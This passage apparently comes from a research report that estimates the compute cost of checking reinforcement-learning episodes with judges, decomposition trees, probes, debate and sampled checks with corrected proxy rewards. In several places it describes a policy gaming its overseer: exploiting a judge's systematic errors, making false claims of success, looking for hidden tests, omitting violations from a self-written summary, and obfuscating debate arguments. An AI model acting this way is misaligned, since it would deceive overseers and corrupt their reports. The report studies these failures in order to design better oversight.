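None of these experiments involved a long agent run. The responses had at most 16,000 tokens, and usually far fewer. But the same arithmetic applies to longer records, because the compute needed to read a response 11 times grows in proportion to its length. For run A, 11 full readings by a model of the policy's size would take at least 73% of the compute, more than the basic tree would. Developers who grade with rubrics already accept a similar ratio on short answers.

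Combining the two methods would take more compute. If the overseer built a separate tree for each of 11 criteria, ρ would be about 21 and φ 95%. It could avoid most of the extra compute by checking all the criteria at once at each leaf. *Co-Evolving Policy and Rubric via Capability Awareness for Open-Ended Generation* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar prompt, which lists all the criteria for a response and requires a verdict on each.

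### Time and compute

A judge that runs on another company's servers can add delays that have little to do with the number of operations. Zhang and colleagues found that computing rewards took a substantial share of training time, which they attribute partly to slow responses from the provider and limits on simultaneous requests. Training for 500 steps took 25.0 hours with fixed criteria. It took 51.4 hours with their own method, CoCA, which rewrites criteria that have become too easy or are still too hard for the policy, and 59.7 hours with another method that adds new criteria during training. Not all of the difference comes from judging, because both of the slower methods also generate twice as many responses.

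Ahmadi, Masnadi Khiabani and colleagues (2026) report a more extreme case in *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards*. They trained a 14-billion-parameter policy on a single workstation GPU and sent each criterion as a separate request to a hosted 120-billion-parameter judge. A training run took about 26 hours, most of which went to judging. Their reward curves cover 1,000 steps. If that was the whole run, each step took about 94 seconds for six responses, compared with 115 seconds for 512 responses in Zhou and colleagues' experiment.

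The local GPU drew an average of 200 to 300 watts out of a maximum of 600. This suggests that it spent much of its time waiting, although writing text also draws less power than an update. Ahmadi and colleagues had chosen the hosted service for its speed, and expected a slower one to make the runs impractically long. A developer with its own servers could avoid much of this delay, so the 26-hour figure is a poor guide to what the same check would require in a large laboratory.

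Developers can also hide the time that a check takes. Zhou and colleagues calculate what would happen if each response went to the grader as soon as it was finished. The step would then take as long as the slower of the two stages, plus the update:

max(40, 60) + 15 = 75 seconds.

A smaller grader, which uses about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters for each token, took 18 seconds instead of 60. The overlapped step would take max(40, 18) + 15 = 55 seconds, the same as if computing the rewards took no time. The grader would still account for 18 of every 73 seconds of hardware work, or 25%.

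This saving lowered the quality of the trained policy, which scored 48.9 on HealthBench when trained with the smaller grader and 56.4 with the larger one. The policy had started at 23.4, so it improved 23% less with the smaller grader, though Zhou and colleagues call the loss slight. The two graders agreed with human experts almost equally well, with kappas of 0.74 and 0.76, so agreement on individual criteria evidently doesn't predict how well a policy will learn from a grader.

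A check can add less training time than its operation count implies if it runs on GPUs that would otherwise be idle. Gao and colleagues found that the longest responses in a batch were 25 to 32 times as long as the median. GPUs that had finished their short responses stood idle until the last long one was done, and an overseer could use that idle time to run checks. Their system lets the judge share GPUs in this way. It also shortens the generation stage, so computing rewards takes a larger share of the reduced total time. The check may therefore become the bottleneck as a developer makes training more efficient.

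Ye and colleagues reduced idle time another way, by letting the policy grade its own responses. This cut the time per step by up to 30% with the same number of GPUs. The number of judgements stayed the same, so the saving probably came from keeping all the GPUs busy. The policy also scored 50.0% on the hard part of HealthBench, against 44.6% for one trained with a fixed judge. This is encouraging for rubric grading, but a policy that grades itself is likely to miss its own errors, and an overseer could hardly rely on it to detect deliberate cheating.

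A check that takes more compute can also make up for it by helping the policy learn faster. After 250 steps and 22.5 hours, CoCA scored 42.2 on hard HealthBench questions, slightly more than fixed criteria achieved after 500 steps and 25.0 hours. Part of this gain came from CoCA's additional responses. When the fixed-criteria method also wrote eight responses per question, its final score rose from 41.9 to 45.5, close to CoCA's 46.9. For run A, training with the basic tree would take the same total compute as training with a reward that needs no compute if the policy learned as much from 35% as many episodes. A better reward seems unlikely to reduce the number of episodes that much unless the compute-free reward is badly misleading.

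For a decomposition tree, compute is likely to be a bigger obstacle than time. If the models write 100 tokens per second, the policy needs 500 seconds to write run A, excluding tool time. The check takes about ten seconds for each of the tree's four levels, or about 40 seconds in total, which is 8% of the writing time. For run B, seven levels take about 70 seconds, while writing takes almost 14 hours. Checks at the leaves can also start before the run has finished. With enough hardware, checking every episode in full would barely slow training down, but by the basic count the developer would still need almost three times as much compute.

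## What makes a full check cheaper, and what is lost?

By the basic count, the tree for run A takes 1.9 times as much compute as generating the run and training on it. An overseer can lower this ratio by reading the text fewer times, using a smaller model, shortening the text first, or using the tree only for runs that a simpler check can't settle. Researchers have measured several of these savings, but they have much less evidence about what the overseer misses as a result.

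### Scoring several criteria in one call

A rubric judge can read an answer once and return the verdicts on all the criteria together, instead of rereading the answer for each one. *RubricEM* (Li, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues, 2026) used this method to train a research agent that searches the web and writes long reports. The agent works in four stages (planning, research, review and answer), and a single call to Gemini 3 Flash scores all four.

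Each training step had 32 questions with eight trajectories each, so the judge made 32 calls to write the criteria and 256 to apply them. Li and colleagues estimate that this cost 60–70% less than the judge of DR Tulu, an earlier research agent. That judge scored only the final answer, but it made a separate call for each criterion. Calls to outside services still limited the speed of training, and after a week the team halved the number of GPUs.

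*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Northcutt et al., 2026) provides a rough measure of the effect on accuracy. When Claude Opus 4.6 judged one criterion per call with medium reasoning effort, it used 21,321 tokens per answer. With three criteria per call and low effort, it used about 7,900 (calculated from the reported ratios), or 63% fewer. The two settings gave the same verdict 95.5% of the time. Some of the disagreement is ordinary variation, because repeated runs of the second setting gave the same verdict only 97.5% of the time. The comparison covers about 110 verdicts and changes both the number of criteria per call and the reasoning effort, so it doesn't isolate the effect of joint scoring.

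Replacing 11 separate readings of run A with one joint reading would lower φ from at least 73% to about 20%. Caching would close much of this gap. If cached tokens cost a tenth of the normal price, 11 separate readings would cost the same as two at full price. Joint scoring does not help the basic tree, because each leaf there answers only one question.

Judging several criteria in one call makes the verdicts somewhat less independent. A judge that misreads the trajectory can get several criteria wrong, and its answer on one criterion may influence the next. Judging three criteria per call seems safe enough on short answers, but judging ten on a 50,000-token record is harder.

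### Smaller judges

Small models are often bad at stating verdicts, but Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* that they may still contain the information a verdict needs. They asked a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters whether science answers met given criteria. Measured against GPT-4o's verdicts, the model's written verdicts had a macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for "yes" and "no") of 0.443. They then trained a linear classifier, called a probe, to predict the verdict from the model's internal state at the end of the prompt. Without any change to the model, the probe scored 0.835.

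Next, they trained the same 4-billion-parameter policy with each of two judges. The policy's score before training was 0.232.

| Judge | Judging time | Total training time | Final policy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on a 1.7B model | 2.33 hours | 8.9 hours | 0.643 |
| Written verdicts from an 8B model | 24.98 hours | 11.2 hours | 0.594 |

Judging time fell by a factor of 10.7, but training finished only 21% sooner, because many judge calls had been running in parallel and the rest of the training took as long as before.

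The probe-trained policy's higher score is weaker evidence for the probe than it appears, because GPT-4o both labelled the probe's training data and scored the final policies. The probe had therefore been trained on GPT-4o's preferences, while the 8B judge had not. In a blind comparison, people preferred the probe-trained policy to the untrained one in 72 of 100 cases. This is evidence that training with the probe helped, but it doesn't compare the probe with the 8B judge.

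More accurate probes also didn't produce better policies. Probes on 4B and 8B models agreed slightly better with GPT-4o, but the policies trained with them scored only 0.588 and 0.506. Xie and colleagues suggest that the larger probes gave too many answers nearly the same high score, which left little signal for GRPO training.

A probe's performance also depends on the kind of text it was trained on. The 1.7B probe's score fell to 0.741 on answers from two other model families. A policy's outputs change during training, so a developer would probably have to label new examples from time to time. This need not be expensive, since the labels for the probe used in training cost about $2.43.

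Suppose the leaves of run A were probes on a model a tenth of the policy's size, and code combined their answers. If each leaf read 2,000 tokens and wrote none, ρ would be 0.1 and φ would be 9%. But a probe returns only a number, not a description of what its piece contained, so this design suits only violations that fit inside a single piece.

### How good the judge has to be

Plesner and colleagues compared many more judges. They screened 52 models, selected 12, and used them to train policies with up to 8 billion parameters on questions about health, finance and law. Three frontier models (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) scored the resulting policies and also served as the reference for the judges' accuracy. These are some of the results on hard health questions:

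| Judge used in training | Agreement with reference (F1) | Score of 8B policy | Score of 1.7B policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.26 |
| GPT oss 20B | 0.78 | 0.28 | 0.21 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.76 | 0.34 | 0.27 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.76 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.71 | 0.32 | – |
| LFM2 24B | 0.54 | 0.21 | 0.03 |
| No training | – | 0.16 | 0.08 |

Gemma 4 26B did as well as any judge here. Grading 1,000 health answers with it cost $0.45, compared with $133 for Opus 4.6. Averaged over all subjects, 8B policies trained with it scored 1.0 point out of 100 lower than those trained with the best available judge, and grading cost 98.8% less than with the reference models. Choosing the cheapest judge with at least 80% accuracy saved 99.7% but lost 2.7 points on average, and 6.2 points on the broader set of health questions. The reference models cost too much to use in training,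 so it is unclear whether they would have produced better policies.

A judge's agreement with the reference poorly predicted how the policies trained with it would turn out. Qwen3 8B agreed with the reference as closely as Gemma 4 26B did, yet its policies ended up worse than untrained ones, and Plesner and colleagues could not determine why. With LFM2 24B as judge, the 1.7B policy's answers shrank from an average of 808 tokens to about one. A developer would therefore have to try a cheap judge in training before relying on it.

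Most of the saving came from lower prices per token. Opus 4.6 used 3.9 times as many tokens as Gemma 4 26B but cost 296 times as much. φ depends instead on the judge's size relative to the policy's, and by that measure these judges were not especially small. Gemma 4 26B uses about 4 billion parameters per token, half as many as the 8B policy, and the model underlying Xie and colleagues' probe was a little under half the size of their policy. A judge half the policy's size would lower run A's φ from 65% to 48%. Lowering it to 16% would take a judge a tenth of the policy's size, and these successes don't show that a judge that small would be good enough.

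### Random and systematic errors

Random errors in the reward do little harm because success still receives a higher reward than failure on average, and the noise averages out over many episodes. If a judge reverses 20% of its verdicts at random, for example, a success receives 0.8 on average and a failure receives 0.2. In earlier experiments on programming tasks, Plesner and two colleagues reversed up to 20% of test results at random, and performance fell by only about one point.

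Training can teach a policy to exploit a systematic error in the judge. Suppose the policy solves half of its tasks honestly, and the judge always accepts a certain kind of false claim of success. Honest attempts get an average reward of 0.5 and these false claims get 1, so training favours the false claims, and more episodes make the problem worse. The judge could still have scored 99% on a test before training if such claims were rare then.

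The results with cheap judges only partly address this danger. The judges were real models with their own biases, so their errors were not purely random, and most of the policies improved anyway. But Plesner and colleagues did not specifically test whether the policies exploited the judges. They measured the judges' accuracy on a fixed set of answers, not on what the trained policies wrote, and the models that scored the policies may share the judges' biases. Training also lasted only about 100 steps for health and 50 for finance and law.

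In finance and law, answers grew from around 2,000 tokens to about 4,900, close to the limit of 5,000, whichever judge Plesner and colleagues used. This could be a sign of exploitation, since the extra text may have been padding that the judges happened to reward. It may also have been useful detail, and there is no way to tell which from the data. Plesner and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Liu and colleagues in which policies did learn to exploit their judge's biases.

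The title's claim therefore seems reasonable for general answer quality. It only weakly supports using a low-compute judge to look for deception, where the policy gains most from finding what the judge misses.

### Checking a summary

Much of a long chain of reasoning consists of abandoned attempts and repeated calculations. *OPV* (Wu, Kong and colleagues, 2025) uses one model to condense the reasoning into the steps that lead to the answer, and a second to look for the first wrong step. People can also label the shorter solutions faster, which helped the team collect 40,000 expert annotations to train the second model.

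Suppose a summariser of the policy's size reads run A's 50,000 tokens and writes 5,000. The tree for the summary needs only 13 calls. Together, the summariser and the tree take 188,000N operations, about a quarter of the basic tree's compute, giving a ρ of 0.47 and a φ of 32%. The summariser accounts for more than half of those operations, so even a perfect check of a very short summary couldn't bring φ much below 20%.

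The trained 32-billion-parameter model scored an F1 of 83.1 at deciding whether solutions contained an error, compared with 76.3 for the larger Qwen3-Max-Preview. Both models read the same condensed solutions, so the difference in scores is evidence that the training helped, but it doesn't show how summarising affects accuracy.

Wu and colleagues found some direct evidence that bad summaries can cause false alarms. They used their model to check 674,000 mathematical solutions from a public training set, and it flagged 53,700 as faulty. To save compute, they gave it the short solutions that the original model had written after its reasoning. Experts reviewed 50 of the flagged solutions and found that 44 were faulty. Of the six false alarms, two came from summaries that had left out a logical step. Because the experts reviewed only flagged solutions, they could not find cases where a summary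 had left out an error or quietly repaired it.

The opposite mistake is more serious for an overseer. Dropping an abandoned attempt is harmless in mathematics because the answer doesn't depend on it, but in an agent run the abandoned attempt may be the violation. If an agent looks for the hidden tests, fails to find them and then solves the task honestly, the summary would show only the honest solution. If the policy writes the summary, training also encourages it to omit anything that would lower its reward.

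### Checking with ordinary code

Some questions don't need a model. In *Plug-and-Play Verifier for Decoupling Process Reward in Stabilizing Long-Horizon Agentic Reasoning*, Xu, Pei and colleagues (2026) extract concrete items from a run and check them with fixed rules. For instance, code can confirm that a quotation appears in its source, that an equation holds, or that a recorded version of a program passes the agent's own tests. The researchers turn the results into a reward for individual steps, which they add to the reward for the final answer.

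Adding the rule-based checks to the final-answer reward raised a 4-billion-parameter policy's average accuracy on five benchmarks from 45.0% to 48.0%. Replacing the rules with a 9-billion-parameter judge model gave 46.4%. Some of the differences are tiny, and on one mathematics benchmark the rules beat the judge by only one problem out of 30. The judge did slightly better on problems with images (35.2% against 34.5%), where the rules could check which part of an image the agent had looked at but not whether the agent had understood it.

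Persuasive writing can't sway fixed rules, and most rules take almost no compute. If code settled half of the tree's questions for run A, φ would fall from 65% to 48%. But the rules test only narrow properties. A quotation can be genuine and still not support the agent's conclusion, and a policy might learn to fill its reasoning with equations that are true but irrelevant.

The rules also seem to need a good final reward. In one test, Xu and colleagues rewarded the policy only for finding the evidence that human annotators had marked as right. Accuracy was 47.3%, barely above the untrained model's 46.8%. Rewarding only the final answer gave 57.7%, and using both rewards gave 61.4%. Many tasks that need a decomposed check have no known answer on which to base a final reward. The runs were also short, and the rules mostly applied to one turn at a time.

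### Sending doubtful cases to a stronger check

An overseer can give every run a cheap check and build the tree only when the result is unclear. Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026) work out the best rule for this in *When to Trust the Cheap Check*, for a cheap check that gives a score W between 0 and 1. They assume at first that the score is calibrated, meaning that answers scoring 0.8 are right 80% of the time.

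Let W be the score an answer receives, read as the probability that it is correct. If a strong check costs 1, a wrong acceptance costs a and a wrong rejection costs b, then accepting the answer has an expected cost of a(1−W) and rejecting it has an expected cost of bW. The overseer should accept, reject or run the strong check, whichever costs least. If a and b are both 10, it should accept when W is above 0.9, reject when W is below 0.1 and use the strong check in between. The saving depends on how often the scores fall near 0 or 1. A check that gave every answer the average success rate would be calibrated but useless for telling correct answers from wrong ones.

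Scores are rarely calibrated, so the algorithm adjusts the two thresholds as it runs. It also sends a random few of the confident cases to the strong check, because only that check can show whether an accepted answer was bad.

They tested the method on Sudoku, where a model fills in one digit at a time and a wrong digit can ruin the puzzle:

| Method | Puzzles solved | Strong checks per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
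| Strong check on every step | 44.2% | 5.32 |
| Two thresholds, 1% target for each error rate | 43.1% | 2.87 |
| Two thresholds, 5% target | 42.1% | 2.06 |
| Two thresholds, 20% target | 36.2% | 0.76 |
| Cheap check only | 33.6% | 0 |

The 1% target avoided 46% of the strong checks and lowered accuracy by about one point. On the hardest mathematics problems, where the weak check's scores were less decisive, avoiding 29% of the strong checks lowered accuracy by 3.5 points.

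For run A, an end-to-end check could come first and would have a ρ of 0.26. If 54% of runs then needed the tree, as in the Sudoku test with the 1% target, the total ρ would be about 1.3 and φ would be 56%. If only 20% needed it, φ would be 39%. The first check would lower the total ρ if it settled more than about 14% of runs.

Kiyani and colleagues tested the method on finished models, not in training. Their guarantee holds even if answers change in response to earlier verdicts, as a policy's would in training, but it covers only the average error rate, so the policy could concentrate its errors in one kind of run that the cheap check confidently accepts. The guarantee is also loose. With 10,000 bad runs and strong checks on a tenth of the confident cases, the guarantee at 95% confidence allows the share of bad runs accepted to exceed the target by more than nine percentage points. Checking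 only some episodes, with no cheap check on the rest, raises further problems for training.

### Letting an opponent choose what to check

Debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, cuts the judge's work much further. One model defends a claim, such as "this run followed its instructions", by splitting it into smaller claims. An opponent picks the one it thinks is false, and the defender then splits that one. After a few rounds they reach a claim small enough for the judge to check directly, and the verdict on that claim decides the debate.

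The judge follows one path down the tree, so the number of rounds depends on the tree's depth rather than its number of leaves. With five claims per split, run A takes three rounds and run B takes six, and the judge examines only one leaf in each. This matters most if the judge is a person, who would read one piece of run B instead of 10,000.

The compute doesn't fall as far, because the opponent has to read the run to know where to look. For run A, ρ is 0.3 and φ is 23% if an opponent of the policy's size reads the run once, each side writes 1,000 tokens per round, and one leaf is judged. The 23% is still well below the tree's 65%, but it leaves out the compute for training the opponent.

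All this assumes that an honest opponent can find the flaw. In 2020, Beth Barnes described a way for a dishonest debater to prevent this, now known as the obfuscated arguments problem. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with prime numbers. Suppose a debater claims that a large number is prime when it is the product of two large primes. A quick test shows both sides that the number has factors, but no known method can find them in a reasonable time. The debater divides the smaller numbers into ranges and claims that no range contains a factor. The opponent knows that one of these claims is false but can't tell which, so it picks almost at random and usually loses.

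In run B, an opponent choosing at random would pick a single bad piece about once in 10,000 debates. The problem also occurs in practice, as obfuscated arguments arose unprompted in Barnes's experiments with debate. One earlier solution made the defender write out the entire argument in advance, but that gives up most of the saving.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose that the opponent, now called the estimator, should only have to estimate how likely each claim is to be true. The defender, or prover, then picks an estimate to dispute, labels it too high or too low, and splits that claim further. If the prover got the direction right, it is rewarded in proportion to the size of the error. Each round's estimates must be consistent with those of the previous round, and in the last round the judge decides the truth.

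Suppose one of b claims is false and neither side can tell which. The estimator gives each claim a 1/b chance of being false. The prover will probably pick a true claim, for which the estimate is off by only 1/b. If the prover hides the flaw again in the next round, the error there is about 1/b². Obfuscation therefore helps the prover very little. The estimator can win on average without finding the flaw, using computation comparable to the prover's in the paper's theoretical sense.

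An honest prover can win only if it has the correct answer to every smaller claim and its argument is stable. An argument is stable if, when each smaller answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most Kε, for some modest K. For example, if two thirds of studies support a drug's effectiveness, the claim that most studies support it has a K of 4, however many studies there are. The protocol rejects even a true claim if the only available arguments for it are unstable. An earlier version of the paper defined stability incorrectly, which led to an error in the main theorem. The July 2026 version corrects this.

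Stability is a serious obstacle for checking a run. With d rounds, training needs on the order of K^d debates to get a useful signal. For six rounds, that is 64 debates if K is 2. But suppose a run is sound only if every piece is sound, and each claim splits into five. Reversing one of the five answers at random makes each answer wrong only a fifth of the time but changes the conclusion every time, so K is 5. Training then needs about 5⁶, or 15,625, debates. That is more than the number of leaves in run B, so the saving disappears when one bad step spoils the run.

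Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept that some arguments, such as mathematical proofs, depend on every step, and suggest checking those with formal proof checkers, but no such checker usually exists for an agent's log. The estimator may also need a great deal of compute. The paper's bound on the estimator's calls to the prover's model includes the factor b·2^(3b), where b is the number of claims per split. With five claims, that factor is about 164,000. A trained estimator would presumably need far fewer calls, but the results so far are theorems, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave experiments with language models to later work.

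## Does checking a sample of episodes still train the policy well?

An overseer can also run the full check on only a share q of the episodes. For run A, checking every episode with three votes per subcall has a ρ of 5.6 and takes 85% of all compute, while checking a tenth of the episodes takes 36%. These figures don't measure how well the policy learns when nine in ten episodes have no verdict.

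Checking a sample of episodes is worthwhile only if the policy can also learn something from the unchecked ones. If training ignores those, the policy learns from only as many episodes as the overseer checks, and the developer gains nothing by generating the rest.

### Learning from unchecked episodes

In 2016, Paul Christiano named this problem semi-supervised reinforcement learning. An agent attempts many episodes but receives a reward for only some of them, chosen either at random or by the agent. The aim is to learn almost as fast as with a reward for every episode. One approach is to train a second model to predict the reward and use its predictions as a proxy when the real reward is missing.

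*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) was the first large test of this approach. People watched pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, and picked the one with the better behaviour. A model trained to predict their choices supplied all of the agent's rewards. People judged about 0.1% of the agent's interactions according to the abstract, and less than 1% according to the full text. The experiments with human feedback took between 30 minutes and five hours of human time.

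On eight simulated robot tasks, training on 700 comparisons nearly matched training on the true reward. Atari games were harder. With 3,300 simulated comparisons, the agent matched or came close to ordinary training on two games, but on two others it never caught up. With 5,500 human comparisons, it failed to get past the first level of Qbert, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing. On a driving game, training on human feedback worked better than training on the game's own score, because people rewarded any progress towards passing other cars.

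These results are encouraging, but a two-second clip usually shows whether a robot is upright or a ball went past the paddle. The verdict on a 50,000-token run may depend on a single step, so it is probably much harder to predict.

Relying on old judgements also caused problems in the experiments. When Christiano and colleagues collected comparisons only at the start of training, the predictor sometimes rewarded bizarre behaviour. In Pong, one agent learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to extremely long rallies.

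### Correcting the proxy

Let R be the verdict of the full check, say 1 for a good run and 0 for a bad one, and let m be the proxy reward. The simplest way to combine them is to use R for checked episodes and m for the rest. Suppose the proxy gives 0.9 to a certain kind of bad run and the overseer checks a tenth of these runs. Their average reward is still 0.81, so training will favour them.

The overseer can remove this bias by enlarging the correction on the episodes it checks:

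- An unchecked episode receives m.
- A checked episode receives m + (R − m)/q.

Of ten such bad runs, nine then receive 0.9 each and the checked one receives 0.9 + (0 − 0.9)/0.1 = −8.1. The rewards add up to zero, the same total that full checks of all ten would give. The totals also match on average for any other proxy, because the correction (R − m)/q applies with probability q and so averages R − m. The reward is therefore an unbiased estimate of the full check's result, although any errors in the full check itself remain.

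The price is noise. For an episode where the proxy is off by d = R − m, the correction is d/q with probability q and otherwise zero. Its mean is d and its mean square is d²/q, so its variance is

d²/q − d² = d²·(1−q)/q.

If e is the proxy's mean squared error and σ² is the variance of the true verdicts, the corrected reward has a total variance of

σ² + e·(1−q)/q.

When half the episodes are good, σ² is 0.25. An uninformative proxy that gives every episode 0.5 also has an e of 0.25, and checking a tenth of the episodes then raises the variance to 2.5, ten times the original. Averaging out the added noise takes about ten times as many episodes, so using this proxy is no better than ignoring the unchecked episodes. At the same checking rate, a proxy with an e of 0.025 raises the variance to 0.475, or 1.9 times the original.

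An e of 0.025 is a demanding standard. A judge that answers only 1 or 0 has a squared error equal to its error rate, so to meet the standard it could disagree with the full check on at most 2.5% of runs. The judge in *ParaAgent* disagreed with human labels on 11% of quality verdicts, which would correspond to an e of 0.11.

### The best share to check

Checking fewer episodes leaves compute for generating more of them, but makes each reward noisier. A simple model lets us calculate the best balance for the running example, though the result does not come from a training experiment. The model assumes that the number of episodes needed to train the policy is proportional to the variance of the reward.

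Taking the compute to generate an episode and train on it as 1, an episode costs 1 + qρ on average. The compute needed for a given precision is then proportional to

(1 + qρ)·(σ² − e + e/q).

Only two terms of this product depend on q: e/q, which falls as q rises, and qρ(σ² − e), which grows. The total is smallest when they are equal, which gives

q = √( e / (ρ(σ² − e)) ).

With a ρ of 5.6, a σ² of 0.25 and an e of 0.025, the best share of episodes to check is about 14%. The policy then needs 61% more episodes than with full checking, but each takes 1.8 units of compute on average instead of 6.6, so training takes about 44% as much compute.

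The next table gives the best share for three of the checks considered earlier, with the total compute in brackets as a percentage of what checking everything would take.

| Check | ρ | Proxy with e = 0.025 | Proxy with e = 0.11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree, one vote | 1.9 | 24% (66%) | 64% (95%) |
| Tree, three votes | 5.6 | 14% (44%) | 37% (81%) |
| Every leaf runs code for ten turns | 27.5 | 6% (24%) | 17% (63%) |

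Sampling helps most when the full check takes a lot of work and the proxy is accurate. For the basic tree, a proxy that is wrong 11% of the time saves only about 5%.

If e is greater than σ²·ρ/(1+ρ), the formula gives a share above 100%, and it is best to check everything. This limit is about 0.16 for the basic tree and 0.21 with three votes. An uninformative proxy always has an e above the limit. An overseer can lower e a little without a better judge by replacing each verdict with the fraction of runs given that verdict that are good. For a judge that is wrong 19% of the time in both directions, this reduces e from 0.19 to 0.15, just enough to make sampling better than checking everything with the basic tree.

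The proxy also takes compute. If the proxy is an end-to-end check, which has a ρ of 0.26 for run A, the best share with three votes rises to 16% and total compute rises to 50% of what full checking uses.

The same mathematics appears in statistics as prediction-powered inference, which combines a few trusted observations with many predictions from a model. *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2025) uses the corrected estimate to measure a model's average rating, with a cheap rater for every answer and an expensive one for a sample. Its formula for the best sampling rate is the one above, with the cost of the cheap rating replacing the cost of an episode. The paper also derives the same kind of limit beyond which the cheap rater isn't worth using. The formula requires e and σ², which are unknown at the outset, so an overseer would have to check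 a larger share of episodes at first to estimate them.

### From a correct average to a correct update

In the most basic training methods, each episode changes the policy in proportion to its reward, so rewards that are right on average produce updates that are right on average. GRPO doesn't guarantee this because it divides the rewards in each group of attempts by their standard deviation, which the corrections inflate. After this division, a single reward of −8.1 in a group of eight would leave almost no difference between the other seven.

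*Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) analyses a closely related case, in which a judge makes random errors at rates that can be estimated. If the judge accepts 20% of bad answers and rejects 20% of good ones, the learning signal shrinks to 60% of what it would be without errors. Correcting the rewards restores the right average update for Dr. GRPO, a variant that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. Ordinary GRPO also needs an adjustment for the variance. The corrections improved accuracy by up to 6.7 points in mathematics and 1.5 in programming.

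The overseer could avoid the problem by checking every attempt at a selected task and correcting the group's update instead of the individual rewards. It would compute the update once with the proxy's rewards and once with the true verdicts, subtract the first from the second, divide the difference by q, and add the result to the proxy update. The average update would then be the same as with full checking, even with GRPO's division. Very large corrections could still destabilise training. Capping them would reduce the noise but bring back some of the bias.

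Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *DeDPO*, applied this kind of correction to preference training, where a model learns from pairs of outputs and a label for the better one. They trained image generators with human labels for some pairs and AI labels for the rest. They prove that their corrected training objective is equivalent to using the AI label on pairs without a human label and adding an enlarged correction on pairs with one, as in the formula for m and R. Their models performed as well as models trained entirely on human labels, and occasionally better.

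One of their theoretical results requires the AI judge to have been trained on separate data. This matters for an overseer too, because a proxy fitted to the checked episodes will agree with the full check on those episodes even if it is often wrong elsewhere. The corrections will then be close to zero, and the bias will remain. An overseer can avoid this by using each new batch of checks to correct the current rewards before adding it to the proxy's training data.

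In *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026) applied a similar correction to language models that summarise text and hold short conversations. Their models came close to those trained only on human labels and beat those trained on a plain mixture of human and AI labels. They warn that such a mixture generally doesn't remove the AI judge's biases and may reinforce them.

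The method also reweights human labels collected on a different model's outputs, using the ratio of the probabilities that the two models assign to each response. An overseer that reused checks from an earlier version of the policy would need the same correction. For long runs, these ratios can become unmanageable. If the new policy assigned each of run A's 50,000 tokens a probability just 0.1% higher than the old one did, the ratio for the whole run would be about 5 × 10²¹. The human labels should therefore come from fresh episodes generated by the current policy.

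In both experiments, the human labels covered a fixed collection of outputs. In reinforcement learning, the outputs that need checking keep changing, because the policy moves towards outputs the reward favours. If this shift raised the proxy's e from 0.025 to 0.1 while the overseer kept checking 14% of episodes, the variance would rise from 1.6 to 3.5 times the original. Training would slow down, but the average reward would stay correct. The overseer would also see the change in the checked episodes, and could then check a larger share or retrain the proxy.

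### Using the proxy without a correction

Many methods that save labels use the proxy's rewards as they are. This causes less noise, but the policy can learn to exploit the proxy's errors. The proxy reward and the true quality both rise at first, but later the true quality falls while the proxy reward keeps rising, which researchers call over-optimisation. According to *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), over-optimisation happens especially when the proxy was trained on few labels, and it gets worse as the policy's outputs move away from the proxy's training data.

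Researchers can test this cleanly in mathematics by hiding the known answers to some questions. For those questions, they often use a majority vote as a proxy, rewarding each attempt that agrees with the policy's most frequent answer. If that answer is wrong, training makes the policy more confident in it, and the next vote is more likely to be wrong too.

*When Self-Belief Misleads* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways of using a limited number of known answers. The table shows the average score of an 8-billion-parameter policy on six mathematics benchmarks.

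| Source of rewards | Score |
|---|---|
| No training | 25.4 |
| Majority vote for all questions | 36.5 |
| Known answers for a random 20%, votes for the rest | 35.5 |
| Known answers for 20% selected by CARE, votes for some of the rest | 43.6 |
| Known answers for all questions | 44.6 |

Training collapsed with votes alone, and it still collapsed when Wang and colleagues added known answers at random. Training went better when they dropped the questions without known answers, so an uncorrected proxy can be worse than no proxy.

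CARE, the paper's own method, uses two small classifiers. The first predicts which votes are right, and training keeps only the votes it rates most likely to be right. For the remaining questions, the second predicts where knowing the answer would change the update most. CARE requests answers to those questions and discards the rest. With a fifth of the answers, the policy came within one point of a policy trained with full supervision.

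Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *TRAPO*, also found that simply mixing questions with and without known answers achieves little. Adding 3,000 questions without answers to 1,000 with answers, and rewarding the policy's confidence on the unanswered ones, improved accuracy by only 0.6 points. Their own method tracks the policy's success rate on each question during training. For unanswered questions, it calculates this rate using votes in place of known answers, and it uses a question only if the resulting curve resembles those for answered ones. With 4,000 answered and 12,000 unanswered questions, this method outperformed training on 45,000 answered ones. Most of the same researchers report a similar result in *GeoMin* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which compares the policy's internal features for right and wrong attempts and surpasses full supervision with 10% of the answers.

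These results show that a policy can learn well from a small share of labels, but they probably overstate how much checking an overseer of long runs could save. Once the answer to a mathematics question is known, a program can grade every attempt at it. But a decomposed check has to examine each run separately, so checking eight attempts at one task takes eight full checks. Majority voting also requires short answers that code can compare, which most agent runs don't produce.

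### Refreshing the proxy

An overseer can pause training now and then, check some of the policy's latest episodes and retrain the proxy on them, instead of correcting individual rewards. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, tested this on two tasks without clear right answers. Qwen3-8B wrote short stories, with Claude Opus 4.1 as the expert judge, and Claude Haiku 4.5 planned experiments in AI safety research, with Claude Opus 4.5 as the judge. In each case, the proxy was based on the same model as the policy.

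They first trained each policy directly on the expert's scores, which took on the order of 100,000 judgements. They then measured how much of that improvement other methods could recover with fewer expert judgements.

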